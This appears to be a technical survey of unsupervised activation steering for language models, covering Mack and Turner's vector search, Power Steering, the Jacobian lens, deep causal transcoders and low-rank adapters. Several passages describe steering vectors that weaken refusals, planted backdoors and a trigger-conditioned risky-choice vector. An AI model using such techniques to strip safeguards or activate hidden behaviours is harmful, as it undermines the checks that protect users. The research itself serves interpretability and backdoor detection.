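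The size of the improvement is less certain. Mack and Turner give the 63% as an example from one vector, not as an average over the seven. They also counted a response as correct if the right product appeared in any of three set phrases, even after a wrong first guess. Researchers already knew that step-by-step reasoning helps with arithmetic, so a better prompt could have had the same effect. The experiment tests a method meant for cases where nobody knows what to ask for.

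### The Minecraft vector

Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a single question for a larger chat model, Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only changed the wording of the model's usual answer, but two weakened its refusals and two made it answer as if the question were about a game.

One of the game vectors seemed to represent Minecraft, a video game about mining and building. Mack and Turner tested whether it did so in general by asking questions that were unlike the training prompt and made sense both inside and outside the game. When asked how to mine for diamonds, the unsteered model described draglines and processing plants, while the steered model explained how to find diamonds underground with a pickaxe. When asked how to tame a cat, the unsteered model recommended patience and treats, while the steered model recommended raw fish.

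The steered model also made mistakes, telling the user to get raw fish by cooking salmon and to tame a wolf by leaving out a bowl of raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. When Mack and Turner asked the unsteered model how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, it answered correctly. So the vector interfered with the model's knowledge of Minecraft as well as shifting the subject to it, and a name like "the Minecraft vector" describes only the change of subject.

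The other game vector's name has a similar problem. Mack and Turner describe it as a Dungeons and Dragons vector. When they asked whether there was a diamond in the box, the steered model answered yes and gave a price of ten gold pieces. But when they asked how to become invisible, it also listed methods from Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020. "Tabletop role-playing games" seems to fit these answers better.

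Mack and Turner later realised that they had used the wrong chat format for this model. In a preliminary rerun with the right one, the first of the four vectors they examined still produced Minecraft answers, so the result wasn't just a product of the wrong format. These are early results, though, from models with 1.8 and 14 billion parameters. Mack and Turner trained the vectors in each experiment on a single prompt, and they chose the settings and judged most of the outputs by hand. They also found planted backdoors in the smaller models, a stricter test because the experimenter knows what is there.

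### A replication on Llama

Later in 2024, two participants in the AI safety training programme ARENA, who post as 25Hour and Submarat, tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They describe themselves as beginners and had four days for the project. For *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, they trained 128 vectors on one prompt, with the source layer about a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer about three quarters.

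Three vectors switched the model's answers to German, Vietnamese and Chinese respectively. The German was poor. When asked how many legs a dog has, the model replied "Die ein Hund 4. Legs haben", which is ungrammatical and includes an English word. Two other vectors made the model respond somewhat like a crisis counsellor. When asked for a joke, it said that it was there to listen, and when asked about the nearest airport, it gave details of a mental health hotline. 25Hour and Submarat suspect that Llama's developers deliberately trained the model to respond this way. If so, the vectors triggered an existing behaviour on the wrong questions.

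They did not find a Minecraft vector. That isn't strong evidence against the original result, because different features may be easy to elicit in a model with different training, and their model was also much smaller. They did reproduce the general pattern, in which a few of many vectors produce a recognisable change when R is in the right range.

The useful range of R was narrow. 25Hour and Submarat had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the steered text was comprehensible. The share of comprehensible text began to fall once R passed 0.55, and most of the text was nonsense above about 0.9. Judging by eye, they thought the best value was near 0.75, so even at that value some vectors made the text incomprehensible.

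They also looked for an automatic way to choose R. For each value of R, they compared the texts produced by different vectors and computed a score. The score peaked when R was about 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value they had chosen by eye. They call the score "diversity" but define it as the average cosine similarity between the texts, which should be higher when the texts are more alike. The score may be a useful rule of thumb for choosing R in this model, but it is hard to say why it works.

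### Vectors that take the model somewhere new

Critics can object that later layers may respond to a direction the model doesn't normally use, because adding a vector may create activations that no ordinary text would produce. The high-impact argument is that the model uses a direction if later layers respond to it. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, x − 10), where x is how far the activation extends along some direction. If x stays between 0 and 4 on all ordinary text, the neuron always outputs 0. Adding a vector that increases x by 12 makes the neuron output between 2 and 6, which also changes everything that reads from it. The search could easily favour such a vector, although the neuron plays no part in how the model processes ordinary text.

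*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations for a given context but affects behaviour after an intervention. Hidden pathways can be harmless, but they can also mislead a researcher about how the model naturally works. The search runs this risk because its objective does not penalise leaving the range of natural activations. The fixed length R limits how far v can push the activations but does not keep them inside that range.

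Perpendicular steering vectors can do nearly the same thing, so requiring vectors to be perpendicular does not guarantee that a search will find different behaviours. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started from a vector of length 7 that Mack and Turner's method had found in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, and which made the model answer in Python code. They trained new vectors to reproduce its effect on layer 16, requiring each to be perpendicular to the original and to all the others. More than 800 of these still made the model write code.

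Either the model represents something as common as code in many redundant ways, or most of these vectors are artificial inputs that happen to have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner considered both explanations and did not settle on one. The new vectors were much longer than the original, and the ones they shortened to length 7 no longer produced code. This suggests artificial inputs, but the training had not encouraged short vectors, so shorter ones that work may exist. On the other hand, the vectors worked across different prompts. The same procedure also found far fewer close matches for a vector that made the model speak as an alien species, which would be odd if it could produce an artificial input for any behaviour.

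They also averaged the first 20 new vectors, and the average did not produce code. Averaging should preserve any "code" component that all the vectors share, but in 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length, that component can be at most about 22% as long as each vector. Their average is also about 22% as long as each vector, so it may have been too short to have an effect.

The difference in length is the part of this result that best supports the high-impact argument. Hundreds of directions can produce code if the push is large enough, but the original vector did so with a much smaller push. Requiring a large effect for a given length is therefore stricter than requiring any effect, as Mack and Turner's argument needs it to be. Meeting that criterion still doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary text. To test that, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest having the model write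 code without steering and checking whether its activations extend strongly along any of the vectors. The objection matters less for some purposes, such as finding a hidden behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, which requires pushing the model into unusual states.

### Testing whether the directions are special

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the high-impact argument more directly. It starts from the theory that a model with more features than dimensions has to suppress interference between the features. If the theory is right, the model should be more sensitive to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size divided between two.

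They rotate an activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, towards a chosen direction while keeping its length the same. They then record how far they can rotate it before the activation at the second-to-last layer moves past a threshold. After doing this for two directions separately, they repeat it for mixtures of the two. Rescale the pushes so that each direction alone reaches the threshold at size 1. A mixture with x of the first and y of the second then reaches it when

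x^k + y^k = 1,

where k is an exponent that they fit to the data. (They call it p, but it has nothing to do with the p in the search objective.) If k = 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the push, and neither direction is special. If k is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

Vectors built from contrast pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave a k of about 2.3 across six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Directions from Mack and Turner's search gave smaller values that were still above 2, while random directions and principal components gave about 2. In a toy network whose true features were known, k was above 2 along those features and fell towards 2 as the test directions rotated away from them. The search's intermediate values might therefore mean that its directions are only partly aligned with the model's features.

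These differences are real but not large. At k = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% bigger than a push along a single direction. The contrast vectors are cleaner evidence because nobody chose them for their effect on later layers. The search looks for peaks in that effect, so it could favour directions that look special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that a direction is not necessarily a feature just because steering with it gives interpretable results.

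In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-14B, a much newer model about the same size as the larger one Mack and Turner used. On seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour, the method steered the answers more strongly than vectors made from contrast pairs. A search that uses only the model's response to very small changes did almost as well with much less compute.

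## Finding many directions at once from the model's derivatives

Power Steering, the search Ayyub and Strand tested that takes less compute, works from the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the target layer responds to very small changes at the source layer. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith number of the target activation changes as the jth number of the source activation increases. Adding a small vector v to the source activation therefore changes the target activation by about Jv. Because the Jacobian describes the effect of every such small change, a researcher can extract many directions from it at once, whereas Mack and Turner's search optimizes one vector at a time and reruns the model at every step.

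### The directions a model is most sensitive to

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix J into a sum of simple parts:

J = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The right singular vectors vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors at the source layer, and the left singular vectors uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors at the target layer. A small push of length ε along vᵢ moves the target activation by sᵢε along uᵢ, where sᵢ is the corresponding singular value. When the singular values are sorted from largest to smallest, a small push has the largest effect along v₁, and v₂ has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to v₁. When R is very small and p = 2, v₁ is also the vector that Mack and Turner search for.

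Take an activation with only three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and suppose a later layer computes

(2h₂, 5·max(0, h₃ − 1)).

In the data, h₁ is 1 for examples with the label and −1 for the rest, h₂ is noise around 0, and h₃ is always 0. A probe trained to predict the label uses h₁ to classify every example correctly, although h₁ has no effect on the later layer.

The Jacobian is the same at every point in this data. Its first row is (0, 2, 0) and its second row is (0, 0, 0), so the only non-zero singular value is 2, with the right singular vector (0, 1, 0). The Jacobian therefore finds h₂. It misses h₃ because increasing h₃ from 0 has no effect until h₃ passes 1.

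A search with a fixed radius can find h₃ if the radius is large enough. Starting from h₂ = h₃ = 0, a push of length 1 along h₂ changes the later layer by 2, while the same push along h₃ has no effect. At R = 2, pushing along h₂ changes the later layer by 4, and pushing along h₃ changes it by 5. The best direction switches from h₂ to h₃ at R = 5/3, where 2R = 5(R − 1). Dividing the push between the two directions never produces a larger change than using the better one alone.

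Even at R = 2, gradient ascent doesn't always reach the higher peak. From a starting vector in the plane of h₂ and h₃, it reaches h₃ only if the vector's h₃ component is above about 1.19. Otherwise it ends at h₂, so the search needs several random starts.

No probe trained on this data can learn h₃, however many labels the data has. Because h₃ is always 0 in the data, the probe's weight on h₃ never affects its output, so training can't determine what that weight should be. A researcher would first have to find inputs on which h₃ varies.

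### Power Steering

A full Jacobian takes a lot of compute to calculate. At a width of 4,096 it has almost 17 million entries, and ordinary backpropagation needs one backward pass for each of its 4,096 rows. There is also no exact general method for finding singular vectors, according to the textbook section *Power iteration*, so software has to approximate them step by step.

Power iteration starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Automatic differentiation can compute both products without building J. Each round multiplies the part of v along vᵢ by sᵢ², so the part along v₁ soon dominates. Suppose the two largest singular values are 3 and 1 and v starts with equal parts along v₁ and v₂. After three rounds, the part along v₁ is 729 times as large as the part along v₂.

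Ayyub and Strand use block power iteration to find several directions at once. They apply the same multiplication to a set of vectors and make the vectors perpendicular again after each round, which stops them all from converging on v₁. A small final calculation separates the individual singular vectors within the space that the set spans. They estimate that the method takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of source and target layers, or about five rounds of three passes.

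The method takes so little compute that a researcher no longer has to guess which two layers to use. *Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, proposes computing the top directions for every pair of layers to map where the model is sensitive. For one prompt and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, finding the top 12 vectors for every pair took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

In an arithmetic test closely resembling Mack and Turner's, the base model Qwen3-1.7B got about 6% of the problems right without steering. The best vector from 378 layer pairs raised this to 90% by making the model write out its steps. On separate sets of problems, it raised accuracy from 7.5% to 80% on similar questions and from 0% to 71% on two-digit addition, but lowered it from 79% to 68% on harder word problems. The base model could already do 97.5% of multiplications when asked directly, so the vector may mainly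 help it handle the unusual format of the questions.

That vector was the second singular vector for its layer pair. The model was more sensitive to the first, but the first didn't have this effect, so the size of the response is only a rough guide to whether a vector is interesting. Without steering, the model's activations on similar arithmetic prompts extended 3.7 times as far along the arithmetic vector as along random directions, compared with 0.6 times on word problems that did not involve maths. This partly answers the objection that steering only creates artificial states, at least for this vector.

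Singular vectors have two practical drawbacks. First, their sign is arbitrary, because reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves J unchanged, but adding a vector can affect a model very differently from subtracting it. The map of Qwen3-8B covered only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed some behaviours. Second, when singular values are nearly equal, a small error can mix the computed vectors with one another. In the Qwen3-8B map, the values were nearly equal beyond about the fifth vector. Some of these lower-ranked vectors still changed behaviour, but their exact directions are less reliable.

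*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives some support for concentrating on a few directions. In Gemma-2-2B, a few singular values dominated each layer's Jacobian, and the singular value profiles were similar across inputs. However, two Jacobians can have the same singular values and entirely different singular vectors, so this similarity does not show that a vector found on one prompt will work on another.

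High sensitivity may not be specific to any one behaviour, either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies how sharply a measure of steering success curves as the steering vector changes. The curvature depended mainly on the Jacobian of the later layers and much less on the chosen behaviour. So the Jacobian describes something about the model itself, but some of its leading directions could disturb almost everything the model does.

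### The Jacobian lens

The response to a small push depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average it over many prompts to find directions that affect what the model says in general. Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes the final layer as its target. For each source layer they compute

J̄ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_source,t,

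where t is the token position of the push and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts.

To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J̄ and then applies the model's usual final normalisation and output matrix W. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each row of WJ̄ is a direction at the source layer that corresponds to one token.

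Every direction therefore comes with a name, unlike the directions found by Power Steering and Mack and Turner's search. The lens needs no labeled examples, but the vocabulary limits which concepts can appear. In its basic form, the lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express.

An older method, the logit lens, skips J̄ and applies the last steps directly to an intermediate activation. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses give similar results in the last several layers and that the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers. But in roughly the first third of the model, its lists are mostly noise. Unsupervised steering is often applied at about that depth, so the Jacobian lens can't reliably name the vectors found there.

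In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one point in the copied text, the lens's top word was "orange", although the model wrote only the sentence about the painting. A supervised probe could have detected this too, but someone would first have had to think of citrus fruits and collect examples.

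They also tested whether the model uses these directions. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Next they split each concept's activation vector into a small part, built from at most 16 lens directions, and a large remainder. Swapping the small parts put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, though they held only about 6 or 7% of the vectors' variance. Swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

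The lens should have some advantage, because it selects directions for their effect on words and the test measured words. But the gap is large, which shows that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its influence. In the three-number example, making the noise in h₂ ten times larger or smaller would not change the Jacobian.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove the point in general. The directions that averaging selects can explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance in activations. They also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a unit vector v, the size of the averaged response is a product:

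‖J̄v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the response before any cancelling. The factors ρ_τ and ρ_c both lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the response points the same way at all later token positions, and ρ_c is high if the response is the same across contexts.

Suppose a push along one direction changes some output by 3 in half of all contexts and by −3 in the other half. The average effect is 0, so the lens misses this direction. A push that changes the output by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1, so the lens ranks it higher. The lens is therefore good at finding concepts the model handles in the same way everywhere, such as the topic of a document. It could miss a very important feature whose effect reverses depending on an earlier instruction, because the opposite effects cancel in the average.

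To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden states, each moving around a ring of possible values. Because they had designed the sequences, they could calculate in advance which hidden state should have the strongest averaged effect. When they varied how long each state persisted, the lens's singular vectors matched the three states in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied how fast the states moved, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. They used the known states only to check the directions after finding them.

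Nobody knows the right answer for full-sized language models, so Ostrow and colleagues could check only whether the lens's directions had the predicted properties. These directions were consistently more coherent than random ones across all four models. In one model, Qwen3-14B, after the first five directions, the average response to principal components was about as large as the response to the lens's directions, although the principal components were less well ordered.

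The lens has done worse in some other tests. On GPT-2, when averaged over 150 sequences instead of 1,000 prompts, it ranked the correct next word lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. It also did worse on words further ahead in an earlier comparison that used only 30 sequences. That is more surprising, because the lens is meant to pick up what the model may say later. GPT-2 is much smaller than the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, which may be part of the reason.

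Singular vectors also depend on how one measures the size of a change. The last normalisation step in Gemma 4 31B scales some entries of the activation down about 30 times as much as others. The directions that moved the raw final activation furthest had little effect on the model's text, because much of the movement was in entries that this step shrank. Power Steering and Mack and Turner's search also measure plain distance at the target layer, so they could rank directions too highly for the same reason.

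### A small network that imitates many layers

The Jacobian misses effects that appear only when a push is large enough, such as h₃'s. The deep causal transcoder (DCT), a December 2024 follow-up to Mack and Turner's search, is meant to include them. It is a network with one hidden layer, fitted to how changes at the source layer affect the target layer.

Write Δ(θ) for the change in the target activation when θ is added at the source layer, averaged over tokens and prompts. The DCT approximates the effect of a push of length R, in the direction of a unit vector θ, by

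Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ σ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ.

Each term is one hidden unit. The input direction vᵢ determines which pushes activate the unit, σ acts as a gate, the output direction uᵢ is the change the unit makes at the target layer, and αᵢ is its strength. The input directions serve as steering vectors. Unlike Mack and Turner's search, which measures only how far the target activation moves, the DCT also learns in which direction.

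The idea is that simple circuits start many high-level behaviours, even in a deep network. In a model with a backdoor, for example, one layer might write a signal that the trigger is present, and a later layer might read it and write a signal to produce the hidden behaviour. Such a circuit has few steps, though they may be many layers apart. If the source layer comes before the circuit and the target layer after it, the circuit should contribute roughly one term to the sum. Measuring across ten or so layers also filters out changes that later layers damp down. The sum can't represent a computation that needs many steps in sequence, so the approximation treats it as error.

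The averaging in Δ can hide the effect of a push. If a push moves half the tokens one way and the other half the opposite way by the same amount, the average change is zero. The original search avoids this because Mack and Turner's objective adds up distances, which would not cancel.

### Fitting the derivatives

Fitting the network by trying random pushes and recording their effects would take an enormous number of samples, because a random push overlaps very little with any given vᵢ.

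The DCT is instead fitted to the derivatives of Δ at zero. The first derivatives form the Jacobian, T⁽¹⁾. The second derivatives form the Hessian, T⁽²⁾, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as the push grows. Higher derivatives follow the same pattern. With hats for the small network's own derivatives, the loss is

L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖RᵏT⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖², for k = 1, 2, 3, …

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the exponential version as a baseline for its own steering method, gives the same loss. The radius R sets the weight of each derivative. At R = 0.1, the Jacobian is multiplied by 0.1 and the Hessian by 0.01, so the Jacobian tends to dominate. At R = 10, the factors are 10 and 100.

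The DCT has three versions with different gates. The recovery conditions below assume that the layers between source and target compute exactly a sum of gated pairs.

| Version | Gate σ(x) | Derivatives it fits | Condition for recovering the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | Jacobian only | Input directions exactly perpendicular to one another, and output directions too; singular values all different |
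| Quadratic | x² | Hessian only | Provable for suitable algorithms if no two directions are too similar |
| Exponential | eˣ − 1 | All orders | Plausible if no two directions are too similar, but nobody has proved it |

The linear version is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. It needs features to have perpendicular input directions to recover them individually. For example, two equally strong features might have input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and perpendicular output directions. Pushing along either feature's input direction also partly activates the other feature, and gives a total response of about 1.17. Pushing halfway between them, along (0.89, 0.45), gives about 1.26. The decomposition therefore returns this mixture first and the difference between the two features second, and doesn't return either feature by itself.

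If a model has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so this problem is likely to be common. The decomposition also can't return more directions than the activation has entries.

Second derivatives can separate features that overlap. Suppose the two features have squared gates, so that the first output is the square of the push's component along (1, 0) and the second is the square of its component along (0.6, 0.8). The Hessian then contains one matrix per output, and each matrix depends on only one of the input directions. Outputs are generally mixed, but the Hessian's sum of terms can still have a unique decomposition even when the Jacobian's does not.

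The full Hessian is difficult to compute because it has about 69 billion entries at a width of 4,096. One algorithm provably recovers up to roughly d^1.5 random directions at width d (about 260,000 here), but its running time grows as d^6.05. The experiments used a simplified version of orthogonalised alternating least squares, which needs less computation. The original version is guaranteed to work only for far fewer than d directions, and the simplified version has no known guarantee. Like the singular value decomposition, the simplified version cannot distinguish v from −v, because both have the same square.

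The exponential gate avoids the ambiguity of sign and uses derivatives of every order, because all the derivatives of eˣ − 1 at zero equal 1. It might seem to require an infinite series of ever larger tensors. But when the squares in the loss are expanded and summed over k, the terms that involve the real model add up to the Taylor series of Δ. Minimising the loss is then the same as maximising

Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ·Δ(Rvᵢ) − ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)(exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) − 1).

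The first sum rewards each vᵢ for producing a large change along its uᵢ, and an algorithm can compute it just by running the model with Rvᵢ added. The second sum penalises pairs that duplicate each other. With a single pair, the best u points along Δ(Rv), so the problem reduces to finding the v that gives the longest Δ(Rv), which is essentially Mack and Turner's search.

The two forms are equivalent only if R is small enough for the Taylor series to describe the model accurately. They differ in the three-number example because every derivative with respect to h₃ is zero at h₃ = 0, so the derivative loss does not depend on h₃. The quadratic version would find nothing, because the second derivative with respect to h₂ is also zero. An algorithm that runs the model with a push of length 2 can still find h₃. Most language models use smoother functions than max(0, x), so their derivatives are rarely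 exactly zero, but derivatives measured at one point can still be a poor guide to the model's behavior far from that point.

### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

The algorithm for the exponential version, orthogonalised gradient iteration, updates all the directions together. It gets its starting directions from an approximate Jacobian. A random matrix first compresses the target activation to 32 numbers, so this Jacobian has only 32 rows and is cheap to compute. Each iteration then has three steps:

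1. Make the input directions v₁, …, vₘ perpendicular to one another.
2. Run the model with each Rvᵢ added, and calculate the gradients of uᵢ·Δ(Rvᵢ) with respect to uᵢ and vᵢ.
3. Replace uᵢ and vᵢ with these gradients and rescale them to length 1.

Replacing each vector outright is equivalent to gradient ascent with an infinitely large step. This can work because the vectors have a fixed length. At a peak on the sphere, the gradient points in the same direction as the vector, so the replacement leaves the vector unchanged. The iteration is not guaranteed to settle at such a point, but about 10 iterations were usually enough when m was large. After the last iteration, the algorithm solves linear equations for the strengths αᵢ.

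The algorithm makes the input directions perpendicular at the start of each iteration, as a cruder substitute for calculating the penalty for similar pairs. The gradient step comes afterwards, so the final directions can overlap, which a singular value decomposition does not allow. The algorithm doesn't make the output directions perpendicular, because doing so gave less stable and less interesting results. One likely reason is that many source directions lead to the same change at the target layer. Making the input directions perpendicular also prevents one run from learning more directions than the activation has entries, even though the theory allows for more features.

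For m = 512, the exponential version's ten iterations take 5,120 backward passes, only about 25% more than the 4,096 needed for a full Jacobian at width 4,096. On a 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt, finding 512 vectors took about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU. Mack and Turner's original search could need 100 to 1,000 steps per vector, or 51,200 to 512,000 backward passes for 512 vectors. Power Steering uses only 15 passes, but that figure seems to count the work for all the vectors in a round as one pass, and the method finds a dozen vectors rather than hundreds.

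### Choosing R by calibration

The DCT work replaced Mack and Turner's choice of R by eye with a calculation based on how far the model departs from its Jacobian. Draw some random unit vectors vᵢ, compute the response that the Jacobian predicts for each, Jvᵢ, and add up the squared errors at radius R:

E(R) = Σᵢ ‖Δ(Rvᵢ) − RJvᵢ‖².

The method then increases R until E(R) reaches a chosen value λ. If the model uses non-linear steps to suppress interference between features, the interesting computation should begin where the straight-line prediction starts to fail. If R is much larger, the higher derivatives dominate and are probably noisy.

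In the three-number example, only h₃ can cause an error. For a single test direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), the error is 25(0.8R − 1)² once R passes 1.25. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives R ≈ 1.43. At that radius, h₂ still has the larger effect, 2.85 against 2.13, so a search for the single best vector would return h₂. But h₃ is already a separate peak, so an algorithm that keeps several vectors could find both.

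A value of λ = 0.5 worked across several models of about 7 billion parameters, with ten layers between source and target. It gave similar results in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with twice as many layers, again using layers 10 and 20, so the amount of computation need not grow with the depth of the model. But in one modified version of Mistral 7B, the calibrated R of 0.21 was too small to have a meaningful effect, and steering worked only at four times that value.

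*Beyond Linear Steering* also writes E(R) as a sum rather than an average, in the units of the model's activations. Doubling the number of test directions would roughly double E(R), and a model with larger activations would tend to have larger errors. So there is no reason to expect λ = 0.5 to suit every model, and calibration doesn't remove the need to read some steered text.

### How the versions compared

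The exponential version ranked first on held-out prompts that tested for the loss of refusals. The quadratic version came second, the linear version with a compressed Jacobian third, and the linear version with the full Jacobian a distant fourth. Training on more prompts made little difference to any of them.

The order fits the theory that overlapping features matter, but the comparison covered only one behaviour and scored only the best vector from each version. It is more surprising that the compressed linear version did better than the exact one, because compressing the Jacobian discards information. One possible explanation is that an exact decomposition enforces perpendicular directions too strictly, while random compression loosens that requirement. But Power Steering also uses exact singular vectors, and it came close to Mack and Turner's search in a different model. It keeps each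 token's response separate instead of averaging them first, which could account for some of the difference. Nobody has compared the two methods with everything else held equal.

The compressed linear version may be good enough for finding one prominent behaviour, and it takes the least compute of the DCTs. But because it has 32 rows, it can find only 32 independent directions. It also seemed to miss some of the odder vectors that the exponential version found, although nobody measured this systematically. One such vector in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model turned unrelated questions into questions about music theory. With this vector applied, the answer to a question about identity theft described it as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another.

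## Using low-rank adapters instead of single vectors

Mack and Turner's original search, Power Steering and the DCT all produce steering vectors, each of which is added unchanged to the activation at every token. Some behaviours may require adding different vectors at different tokens. A low-rank adapter can do this because the vector it adds depends on the activation it receives.

### Why one vector may not be enough

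Fixed vectors are unreliable even when researchers build them for a chosen behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted the model's answers in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions. A single vector summarises these differences poorly when their directions vary. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Adapt* that one static direction is also not enough for complex tasks that need several abilities together.

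Mack and Turner suggest that the right vector for a token may depend on the token's position and meaning. They also think the model's activations may already linearly encode the information needed to choose it. If so, a small change to a weight matrix could select the vector for each token.

A fixed vector can produce behaviour that varies with the input, so conditional behaviour doesn't always require an adapter. Later layers respond to the vector and the text together. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise, although they added the same vector to the last token every time. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. When they reset the last token's attention queries to their unsteered values in every layer, the trigger stopped working. These queries determine which earlier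 tokens the last token draws on, so the vector probably worked by making the last token attend to the trigger.

### The adapter search

An MLP turns each activation into a long list of hidden numbers, x, and multiplies x by an output matrix W to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Mack and Turner's adapter changes this matrix at the source layer to

W' = W + R·BA.

The adapter therefore adds R·BAx to the MLP's usual output, and this addition differs from token to token because x does. The search uses the same objective as for vectors, the distance moved at the target layer, but adjusts A and B instead of v. Every row of A and every column of B has length 1, for the same reason that v has a fixed length. Mack and Turner also tried limiting the overall size of each matrix and its largest singular value, but thought that fixing the row and column lengths gave the most interesting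 adapters.

With an adapter, the length of the addition depends on x as well as R, so a value of R that suits vectors gives little indication of which value will suit adapters.

A rank-two adapter can move every day on the weekday circle to the next, which no fixed vector can do. Let x be the day's position on the circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Let R = 0.87, let the rows of A be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the columns of B be (−0.43, 0.90) and (−0.90, −0.43). For Monday, the adapter adds (−0.38, 0.78), which gives Tuesday's position, (0.62, 0.78). For Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), it adds (0, −0.87), which gives Friday's. The search wouldn't necessarily find this adapter, because it maximizes the change in the target layer's activations.

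An adapter's flexibility also makes it harder to interpret. A steering vector is one direction, so it might correspond to one feature, but an adapter can add a different mixture of directions at each token. Mack and Turner accept that "feature" is then a loose description of what the search finds. They suggest penalising adapters that act on many tokens, which would leave fewer directions to interpret.

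### The Portuguese adapter

Mack and Turner's main example is the adapter that made Qwen-1.8B reason in Portuguese. They trained it on a single arithmetic problem with no solved example before it, then tried it on the same problem with other numbers. The model answered in Portuguese every time, but its arithmetic was wrong in different ways. The first row below is the training prompt.

| Problem | Correct a × b | What the adapted model did | Its answer |
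|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8 + 2, b = 9 + 1 | 100 | Added 8 and 9 | 17 |
| a = 1 + 2, b = 5 + 3 | 24 | Multiplied (1 + 5) by (1 − 5) | −24 |
| a = 3 + 3, b = 9 + 1 | 60 | Treated a × b as a + b, then multiplied 6 by 2 | 12 |
| a = 2 + 8, b = 8 + 3 | 110 | Added 2 and 8 | 10 |

In all four answers, the model at some point made the same mistake of treating a and b as only the first number in each sum. How it used those numbers varied from problem to problem.

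Mack and Turner tentatively concluded that adapters generalised less coherently than vectors. This didn't surprise them, because an adapter has more freedom to fit the details of its one training prompt. They proposed training on several prompts and rewarding adapters that change the target layer in a similar direction on each. Neither vectors nor adapters exposed a subtle error planted in the model's arithmetic.

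### Twenty sets of adapters

A later experiment on the chat version of Qwen1.5-14B measured change in the model's output instead of at an intermediate layer. The experimenter trained 20 sets of adapters, each with a rank-two adapter in each of the model's 48 layers. The prompts described scenes such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m. or comments on an anonymous forum, to make the model respond less like its usual assistant self.

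If P is the base model's probabilities for the next token and Q is the adapted model's, the loss has the form

−α·KL(P, Q) + β·NLL.

The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P, so the minus sign rewards moving away. With this term alone, the adapted model spread its probability over too many tokens and wrote gibberish. The NLL term counters this by adding a penalty of −log Q(token) for a token sampled from Q. If Q is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 6.9, while a token with probability 0.9 has a penalty of 0.1. Together, the terms favour text that differs from the base model's but has high probability under the adapted model. One pass through 384 prompts was enough to produce recognisable behaviours.

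The experimenter then tested whether each set of adapters acted like a steering vector. They extracted one vector per layer by subtracting the base model's activations from the adapted model's and averaging over all the prompts. They then split the adapted model's answers to 96 new prompts into six random batches and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to describe how each batch differed from the base model's answers. They did the same for answers steered with the extracted vectors. An algorithm paired the six adapter descriptions with the six vector descriptions to maximise their total similarity. The linearity score is this total after normalisation.

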